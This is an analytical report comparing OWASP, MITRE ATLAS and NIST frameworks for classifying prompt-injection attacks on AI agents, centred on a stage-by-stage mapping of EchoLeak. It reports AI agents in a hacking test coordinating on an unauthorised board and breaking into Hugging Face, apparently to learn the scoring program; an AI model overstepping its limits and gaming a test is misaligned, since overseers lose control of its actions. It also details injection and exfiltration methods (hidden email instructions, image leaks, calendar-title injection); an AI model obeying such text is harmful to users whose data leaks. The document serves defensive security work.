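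Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for browser agents, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, with one attempt at each, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers also keep using whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random.

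Much of this evidence depends on one company, Gray Swan. Anthropic and OpenAI both used its attacks, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the same benchmark among its outside tests. A shared test makes comparison easier, but it also gives every developer the same target to train towards, and any type of attack that Gray Swan's participants overlooked would be missing from all the results.

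### Training models to resist

Most of the improvement in these figures seems to come from training. OpenAI uses an automated system called GPT-Red to attack a model during training, so that the model learns to ignore planted instructions while still completing the user's task. OpenAI's internal test also uses GPT-Red, so the 99.79% measures resistance to a kind of attacker the model was trained against. The 8.5% from Gray Swan is better evidence of how well Astra resists attacks that people devised elsewhere.

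Training a model to resist prompt injection does not guarantee a good result. Meta built SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models in the competition, specifically for that purpose. Dziemian and colleagues group it with other openly available models, which they describe as generally less robust than the leading commercial ones.

Better resistance need not make a model less useful. In AgentDojo results from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both more secure and more capable than GPT-4o:

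| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 69.07% | 50.08% | 47.69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 88.66% | 77.27% | 7.31% |

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of security training, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. It also used only one well-known attack, and CAISI's work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that such a score can mean little. OpenAI published its injection results for Astra without a matching usefulness score, so readers can't tell whether the model became more reluctant to act on legitimate instructions in a document. For example, an overcautious model might refuse when a manager asks it to follow the steps in a supplier's return form.

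### Filtering what the agent reads

In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, a detector that screened every tool result for injections cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to about 8%. It also raised many false alarms, and since each alarm stopped the agent, the agent became significantly less useful.

More recent filters also reduce the rate without eliminating it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, and that Meta's guardrails lowered the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. The attack success rate alone is not enough to choose a filter, because a filter that halted every task would have a rate of zero.

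Safeguards help less when the attacker can keep trying. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them.

A low hijacking rate against a fixed set of attacks can also be temporary. Attackers who studied a defence and adapted their text to it have got past defences that previously had a hijacking rate of 0%. This supports OWASP's advice to assume that someone will fool the model.

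### Restricting what the agent can do

Other defences limit what the agent can do if the model follows planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple one, called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model selects the tools it needs for the user's request, and the software withholds the rest. If the manager asks for a summary of her mail, the assistant can use the tool for reading messages but not the one for sending them.

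The tool filter reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, slightly below the rate with the detector. It worked because most attacks in AgentDojo required changing or sending something, while many user tasks only required reading.

The filter fails when the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. This would happen whenever the manager asked the assistant to answer a customer. The filter also fails when the necessary tools cannot be determined in advance, for instance if she asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests. Planted text that takes effect during a later task can also get around the filter.

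Several of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried improved the agent's performance when there was no attack, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's request. Under attack, however, the agent's usefulness fell by 15% to 20% with every defence. A firm would also lose the tasks that made an agent attractive, which are often ones that nobody can plan in advance.

Stricter designs use one model to plan and others to read untrusted text. The planner never sees that text, and the readers can pass back only limited results. Microsoft's FIDES uses a related approach, information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and applies fixed rules to where it may go. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically, meaning the protection does not depend on a model's judgement.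 Dziemian and colleagues recommend this general kind of design because the same attacks worked on so many models, but their competition did not test these surrounding systems, only the models.

Even complete separation would leave some attacks possible. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one listing contains text that makes the model reading the listings always choose that hotel. The agent uses the right tools and sends nothing to the attacker, but it still gives bad advice.

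A developer can also instruct the agent to get the user's confirmation before taking a risky step. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. The tests covered tool misuse in general, not just hijacking. With the policy, harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy is a text instruction that the model has to apply, so it helps only when the model identifies a step as risky.

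## One attack classified in all three frameworks

After a successful attack, a security team has to describe it to others, such as the supplier who must fix the flaw and the managers who must decide whether to keep using the agent. EchoLeak is a good case for comparing how the frameworks classify an attack, because its details are public and MITRE has already classified it. MITRE (2026) added it to ATLAS as case study AML.CS0059 on 30 June 2026, just over a year after Aim published the flaw. The case study cites Ravia's account and Reddy and Gujral's analysis.

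### EchoLeak stage by stage

MITRE splits EchoLeak into 12 steps, which are grouped into seven stages in the table. A dagger (†) marks a published classification of EchoLeak, by MITRE in the ATLAS column and by OWASP in the agent column. OWASP labeled the attack as a whole, so its label appears at the stage it fits best. The other entries are inferences from each framework's definitions, and a question mark marks the doubtful ones.

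The NIST column lists the risk from the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), then the class or capability from the attack taxonomy (AI 100-2), then the AI RMF subcategory. ATLAS numbers omit the AML prefix.

| Stage | LLM list (2026) | Agent list | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker writes the email and sets up a server | None | None | Resource Development: T0065, T0066, T0079 † | No risk or class; Map 5.1 |
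| 2. The email arrives and enters Copilot's search index | LLM09:2026 ? | ASI06 ? | Initial Access: T0093 †; Defense Evasion: T0068 †; Persistence: T0070 † | Information Security; resource control; Map 4.2 |
| 3. Copilot retrieves the email and the model follows it | LLM01:2026 | ASI01 † | Execution: T0051.002 † | Information Security; NISTAML.015; Measure 2.7 |
| 4. Copilot gathers confidential data | LLM03:2026 ? | ASI02 ? | Collection: T0085.000 † | Data Privacy; NISTAML.039; Map 4.2 |
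| 5. The answer hides its source and gets past the link filter | LLM10:2026 | None | Defense Evasion: T0067 † | Information Security; NISTAML.027 ?; Measure 2.7 |
| 6. The browser fetches an image, which carries the data out | LLM10:2026 | None | Exfiltration: T0077, T0025 † | Information Security and Data Privacy; NISTAML.036; Measure 2.4 |
| 7. The company suffers the loss | LLM02:2026 | None | Impact: T0048 † | Data Privacy; Manage 2.4 |

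### The doubtful entries

LLM09:2026 covers poisoned search results, and the attacker wrote the EchoLeak email so that many questions would retrieve it. But the search worked properly, since it returned a message that resembled the employee's question. Repairing the index would have stopped the attack only if Microsoft had also excluded outside mail from it.

ASI06, memory and context poisoning, has the opposite problem because it applies too easily. MITRE's Persistence label supports using it, since the email stayed in the index and a later question could retrieve it again. But by that test, any unread spam message in an indexed mailbox would count as poisoned memory if it contained an instruction. Both labels are best treated as secondary.

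EchoLeak involved tool misuse (ASI02) if the email made Copilot run a new search on the attacker's behalf, but published accounts differ on whether it did. MITRE writes that the email's instructions made Copilot search the user's Microsoft 365 data. In Ravia's account, the model picked out the most sensitive material already in its context window, which would not be tool misuse because the model would not have called a tool.

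Ravia's team ran the attack, and MITRE's own list of steps contains no tool invocation, so ASI02 is better left out. However, MITRE has not been consistent, since its case study of an earlier attack on the same assistant, AML.CS0026, does include tool invocation. In that attack, the security company Zenity sent an email that told Copilot to rely on that email alone when it searched for a supplier's bank details. The user would then have paid the attacker.

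Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) is a doubtful fit because Copilot needed to read the employee's mail and files to do its job, and it could not send email. An assessor could still argue that Copilot had no need to combine a stranger's message with confidential files in one answer. That would count as an excessive permission, although the argument is more about how the product mixed its sources than about any single access right.

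One of MITRE's published labels is also questionable. MITRE classifies the injection in EchoLeak as triggered (AML.T0051.002) because it took effect when the user later invoked Copilot. It classifies the injection in Zenity's attack as indirect (AML.T0051.001), although that injection also sat in the mailbox until the user asked a question. Anyone who searches ATLAS for triggered injections will find EchoLeak but miss a very similar attack on the same product. Searching for the parent technique, AML.T0051, finds both.

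Classifying EchoLeak by stage removes the need to choose between two NIST identifiers. NISTAML.039 covers the data Copilot gathered and NISTAML.036 covers how the data left, so each has its own row. NISTAML.027, an integrity violation, is harder to place. It fits the row for the answer, which is misleading because it conceals where its content came from. It could equally go two rows higher, where the model departed from the user's task by following the email.

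The AI RMF subcategories describe what an organisation should do before, during and after an attack, so they do not correspond to stages of the attack. EchoLeak also involved two organisations, Microsoft and the customer using Copilot. Microsoft could test Copilot's resistance to planted text (Measure 2.7) and change the product. The customer could record which data Copilot reached and what controls it had (Map 4.2), but Ravia believed no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. If he was right, a customer could have followed every subcategory in the table and still been exposed for as long as it used Copilot.

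### Where the frameworks agree

All three organisations recognise indirect prompt injection. It falls under LLM01:2026 in OWASP's list, AML.T0051 in ATLAS and NISTAML.015 in NIST's taxonomy, and the Generative AI Profile describes it under Information Security. All of these clearly fit the third row. A security team can therefore expect suppliers, auditors and government agencies to understand the term.

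The frameworks differ more on text that nobody wrote as an attack. For example, a supplier might ask readers of its newsletter to forward it to their colleagues, and an office manager's AI assistant might then send it to the whole firm. The definitions of prompt injection in OWASP and NIST's Profile both include this accident. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy would not count it because they require an attacker. Two firms using different definitions could therefore report different numbers of prompt injections from identical logs.

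### Where they differ

The frameworks classify different things, which explains most of the other differences.

| | OWASP's lists | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A weakness in an application or agent | A step taken by an adversary | A duty of an organisation (AI RMF) or a class of attack (AI 100-2) |
| Order of events | Not recorded for a particular attack | Recorded in case studies | Not recorded |
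| Likelihood | The LLM list ranks risks by votes and incidents | Maturity rates the evidence for a technique | The organisation makes its own estimate |
| Controls | Design advice for each entry | Mitigations for each technique | Tests, decisions and responsibilities |

*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide that links 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS and the AI RMF, presents the frameworks as complementary for this reason. It describes OWASP's lists as the "what", ATLAS as the "how", and the AI RMF as the governance that keeps defences in place over time. This describes their purposes fairly but makes combining them sound easier than it is. In EchoLeak, one OWASP weakness (LLM10:2026) corresponds to three ATLAS steps, and the three preparatory steps MITRE lists have no corresponding OWASP weakness.

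Each step in an ATLAS case study has a number and a link to the steps that follow, so a defender can look for the earliest step at which a control could have stopped the attack. The order is not always chronological. In the EchoLeak case study, MITRE lists the email's harmless-looking wording after the step in which the researchers sent the email, although they must have written it first. MITRE also divides a single image request into two exfiltration steps, one for displaying the image and one for routing the request through Teams. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to compare how complex two attacks were.

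A sequence of steps can also reveal a mistake that vendors repeat. In November 2023, the research site Embrace the Red showed that a shared Google document could make Google's Bard chatbot leak a user's conversation through an image. Google restricted which domains could supply images, but the attacker's script ran on a Google-owned domain, so the restriction allowed it. Microsoft's policy failed in much the same way in EchoLeak, when an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request. LLM10:2026 would cover both leaks, but a reader would need the descriptions of the steps to see that a vendor had trusted its own domain too far.

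**Likelihood.** Neither the rank of an OWASP entry nor the maturity of an ATLAS technique measures how likely an attack is, though people use both that way. Votes made up three quarters of the weight in the OWASP ranking, and the incident data did not measure losses, so the ranking can't support CyberSaint's claim that the rise of Excessive Agency from sixth to third is "the clearest signal that loss now concentrates in autonomy".

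MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a filter that sorts ATLAS techniques by maturity, so that users could "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". But the maturity ratings reflect the evidence for each technique, not the threat it poses, so a team that hid every technique rated below Realized could hide prompt injection.

ATLAS has a more useful field for this purpose, which marks each case as an exercise or an incident. Ten of the 11 most recent cases in the July 2026 release, including EchoLeak, are marked as exercises.

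In one ATLAS incident, an unknown attacker stole email through an agent's tool without planting any text. The attacker published a copy of a tool that lets agents send mail through the delivery service Postmark. After the copy passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every message to their own address. OWASP would call this a supply chain attack (ASI04). A firm worried about stolen mail therefore has at least as much evidence for checking its tools as for screening its inbox.

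For EchoLeak, the choice of framework would have changed which controls a team tried first. A team starting from ASI01 would have screened incoming text and checked the agent's goal, but a screening classifier was one of the safeguards that failed. Restricting tool calls after the agent reads untrusted data was the ATLAS mitigation that looked most useful for the office manager's assistant. It would not have stopped this leak, because the data left when the browser fetched an image, without a tool call by the model. A team starting from LLM10:2026 or AML.T0077 would have looked at how the output was displayed, where a stricter rule on images would have blocked the zero-click version.

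Using the AI RMF could have led Microsoft to make someone responsible for finding the weak point, although the framework would not have identified the display as that point. Part of Microsoft's delay in fixing EchoLeak came from getting the right teams up to speed. OWASP's and MITRE's labels would not have shortened that delay, but the AI RMF's Govern function covers preparation such as assigning responsibility in advance.

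### The missing zero-click category

None of EchoLeak's labels in the three frameworks means "zero-click". Zero-click is not an entry on either OWASP top-ten list or among the Profile's 12 risks, and NIST's taxonomy has no property for what the victim does. In ATLAS, the term appears in the title of the EchoLeak case study and in the description of the image step, but MITRE assigned no tactic or technique for it. The case study's fields record the actor, the target, the date and whether it was an exercise, but not what the user did.

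A reader can work out the user's part from MITRE's descriptions, as this comparison of six cases shows.

| ATLAS case | What the user did | Did the user open, click or approve anything of the attacker's? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio customer service agent (AML.CS0037) | Nothing; the agent acted on incoming mail | No |
| EchoLeak (AML.CS0059) | Asked Copilot a question | No |
| Gemini calendar invitations (AML.CS0063) | Asked about upcoming events, then replied to the assistant | No |
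| AI ClickFix (AML.CS0055) | Asked an agent to visit the attacker's website | Debatable; the user chose the site, but the agent clicked the button |
| Lenovo support chatbot (AML.CS0060) | Opened a chat transcript in the normal course of work | Yes |
| Slack AI (AML.CS0035) | Asked a question and received a link that leaked data when clicked | Yes |

The attack on the customer service agent is the only one of the six that is zero-click in the strictest sense. Zenity built the agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and modeled it on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. The agent monitored an inbox and acted on each customer's message without waiting for an employee. The researchers' emails made it retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. A search of ATLAS for "zero-click" could miss this attack because its title doesn't include the term, though the search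 would find EchoLeak, which is zero-click in a less strict sense.

The attack on Gemini required only two ordinary actions from the user. Researchers at SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation. The instructions took effect only after the user's next reply, which could be as short as "Thanks". Different versions of the attack deleted calendar events, operated lights and a boiler, and started a video stream from the user's device.

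In the Lenovo case, the "user" was a customer support employee. The researchers made the chatbot produce a harmful web page element, which Lenovo's system saved in the chat history, and then asked to speak to a human. The element ran when the employee opened the transcript. MITRE labels that step User Execution but doesn't apply the label to EchoLeak, which didn't need anyone to open the attacker's material. The label doesn't reliably mark this difference across ATLAS, because MITRE also applies it to agents' tools that a user never chose.

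Without a separate label, an organisation can't count how many attacks employee training could have stopped. Training might help with the Slack link, but it wouldn't protect the customer service agent, because no employee is involved. The organisation also can't easily find the agents that act on strangers' messages unprompted, which an attacker can reach at any time without waiting for someone to ask a question.

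A team can make up for this by adding one field to its own records, with values such as "no action", "used own assistant", "chose the attacker's item" and "opened, clicked or approved". The field separates the first two rows of the table, which CVSS would probably score alike.

### An intrusion with no outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. No outside attacker had planted instructions.

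OWASP's lists can cover this. Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) applies to damaging actions whatever caused the model's output. The root cause was that the hacking tools could reach too far and the agents could do too much without a check, which OWASP would call excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Excessive functionality fits poorly, because a hacking test needs hacking tools. On the agent list, Rogue Agents (ASI10) fits more closely than it did for EchoLeak, because the agents acted harmfully outside the purpose of the test. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) concerns altered, faked or intercepted messages, whereas the reported problem was that the agents could communicate at all.

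NIST's four functions also apply, because they do not depend on the cause of a harm. OpenAI would have to map what the test environment could reach, monitor the agents while they worked (Measure 2.4) and be able to stop them (Manage 2.4). Unlike EchoLeak, the intrusion appears to count as a control incident under NIST's October practices, since nobody had instructed the agents to attack a real company and they got past their operator's safeguards. NIST's attack taxonomy has a class for EchoLeak but none for agents that start an attack themselves.

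ATLAS is harder to apply because all 16 tactic descriptions in its July 2026 release begin with "The adversary is", and whether there was an adversary depends on which company is investigating. To Hugging Face, the agents were intruders like any others, so an investigator there could name them as the actor and record how they entered and what they reached. ATT&CK would probably work better for the parts of the intrusion that involved ordinary servers and accounts.

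ATLAS can be used to describe what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not how OpenAI lost control of them. An investigator at OpenAI would want to know why agents in a test attacked a real company, and ATLAS has no technique for that. Its Execution tactic covers getting an adversary's code to run, but no outsider supplied code here. The investigator could classify the incident by treating the agents themselves as the adversary. But ATLAS mitigations mostly keep an attacker's influence away from an AI system, so they would be less useful against a system that caused the problem without an attacker.

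### How far to trust the crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another, so that a team can classify an attack in one and look up the matching entries in the other. OWASP published two crosswalks in the summer of 2026.

The first is part of the 2026 LLM list, published on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP mapped the ten risks to nine external frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News places the mapping in Appendix A and names eight of them: MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE; NIST's AI RMF and Generative AI Profile; the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix; and OWASP's own lists for agents and for data security. The last two aren't really external, but they are useful because classifying many attacks requires both the LLM list and the agent list.

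These frameworks differ so much that a link between their entries can mean several things. A link between LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051 would mean that the two entries describe nearly the same event, while a link between LLM01:2026 and Measure 2.7 would mean that an organisation should test for that event. A link between LLM10:2026 and AML.T0077 would mean only that the entries partly overlap, because the OWASP entry also covers scripts and database commands that have nothing to do with leaking data through a display. A reader who treated all three links as equivalent might wrongly conclude that a supplier had dealt with prompt injection because it had tested for it under Measure 2.7.

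The frameworks also change at different speeds. MITRE updates ATLAS every month, while almost two years passed between OWASP's last two LLM lists. By July 2026, MITRE had numbered its ATLAS case studies up to 68, about twice the total ten months earlier unless it had withdrawn many. A crosswalk should therefore name the ATLAS release it used so that readers can check its links. It will still omit techniques MITRE adds later, so a missing link may only reflect the date of the mapping.

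The second crosswalk, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), is much larger. Published on 1 September, it maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. That makes 1,275 possible pairings of a vulnerability with a framework, and each can involve several controls. Few people know all 25 frameworks well enough to check every pairing. OWASP suggests using the crosswalk to find relevant controls and to assess gaps in coverage. It is better suited to the first use, because a user can read a control and see whether it fits. A team that wants to show an auditor that it has no gaps needs every link to be right, so it should rely only on links that a named and qualified person has reviewed.

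pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same project. Its coverage table has 20 frameworks and three OWASP lists, with a tick in every cell. The frameworks include a standard for payment cards (PCI DSS) and two sets of guidance for industrial control systems. Each tick indicates only that someone has written a mapping, and some of those controls may have little to offer against hidden text in an email. A coverage table without a single blank cannot help a team choose between frameworks.

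### An error caused by renumbering

That earlier version also used the 2025 numbering of the LLM list, as does *Framework Mapping and Comparison*. Looking up an old number in the new edition can lead a reader to the wrong controls. Suppose an assessor in 2025 recorded a mail assistant with unnecessary permission to send messages as "LLM06", which then meant Excessive Agency. In 2026, a colleague looks up LLM06 in the new edition and finds Unbounded Consumption. She limits how many requests the assistant can handle, which controls its running costs but leaves it able to email anyone.

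The error also happens in reverse. If a firm in 2026 uses LLM06 to report an attack that ran up its computing bill, a crosswalk based on the 2025 edition will direct the firm to tool permissions.

Cyber Security News made this kind of mistake in its article on the 2026 edition. The article lists Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, which was its number in 2025. LLM10:2026 is Improper Output Handling, the entry that best describes EchoLeak's image leak. A reader who looked up LLM10:2026 in the article would find a description of rising costs and overloaded computers, and would have no reason to examine how the assistant displays images.

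Both numberings will probably circulate for years. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in its first 48 hours, but old test reports, contracts and software settings will keep their 2025 labels. Writing the entry's name beside its number and year lets a reader notice a mistake.

### ATLAS cases tested against OWASP's list

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026), a short conference paper, is the best independent check on how well ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications match. Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP list using directed content analysis, which means they started with OWASP's categories and looked for them in each case study. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

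Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS, partly because the two organisations collect evidence differently. ATLAS describes the actions of adversaries, so it has little reason to include cases where a model gives wrong advice or deletes a file by mistake. OWASP covers both in its entries for misinformation and excessive agency. Failures in a category with few ATLAS cases may therefore still cause a great deal of harm.

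The second gap concerns weaknesses specific to one type of input, such as text, images or sound. ATLAS covers all kinds of AI. Its cases include altered logos on phishing pages that misled an image classifier, and face-swapped video that passed a phone's identity check. OWASP's list doesn't cover attacks like these, largely because it was written for applications built on language models. This is a problem for a company that runs a face recognition system but uses only OWASP's list. It matters less for an office assistant. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list narrows the gap somewhat by including material on instructions hidden in images and audio.

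The third gap is that OWASP's list does not cover how adversaries prepare. This gap matters most for zero-click attacks, which often depend on preparation to work. According to MITRE, Zenity's researchers prepared their attack on Copilot by first learning that it indexes every email, even unopened ones. They then probed it to discover its search function and the markers it used to separate parts of a prompt, and tested their wording on another copy of the assistant. Defenders could still act on such preparation, for example by watching for messages containing questions about an agent's tools.

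The method may have overstated the match. Researchers who look for ten broad categories in a case will usually find at least one, and a case can match an OWASP entry even if most of its steps do not. EchoLeak provides a small test of whether the individual steps match. It was probably not among the 52 cases, since MITRE had published that many by February 2026 and added EchoLeak in June.

Five of the attack's 12 steps match an entry in the 2026 LLM list fairly clearly: the injection, the manipulated answer, the two steps of the image leak and the final loss. Another four are doubtful matches (three steps in delivering and indexing the email, and one in gathering data). The three preparatory steps match no entry. One attack cannot confirm a pattern across 52, but the result is consistent with an uneven alignment, and the unmatched steps are the ones that would be expected from Ogbanufe and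 Agrawal's third gap.
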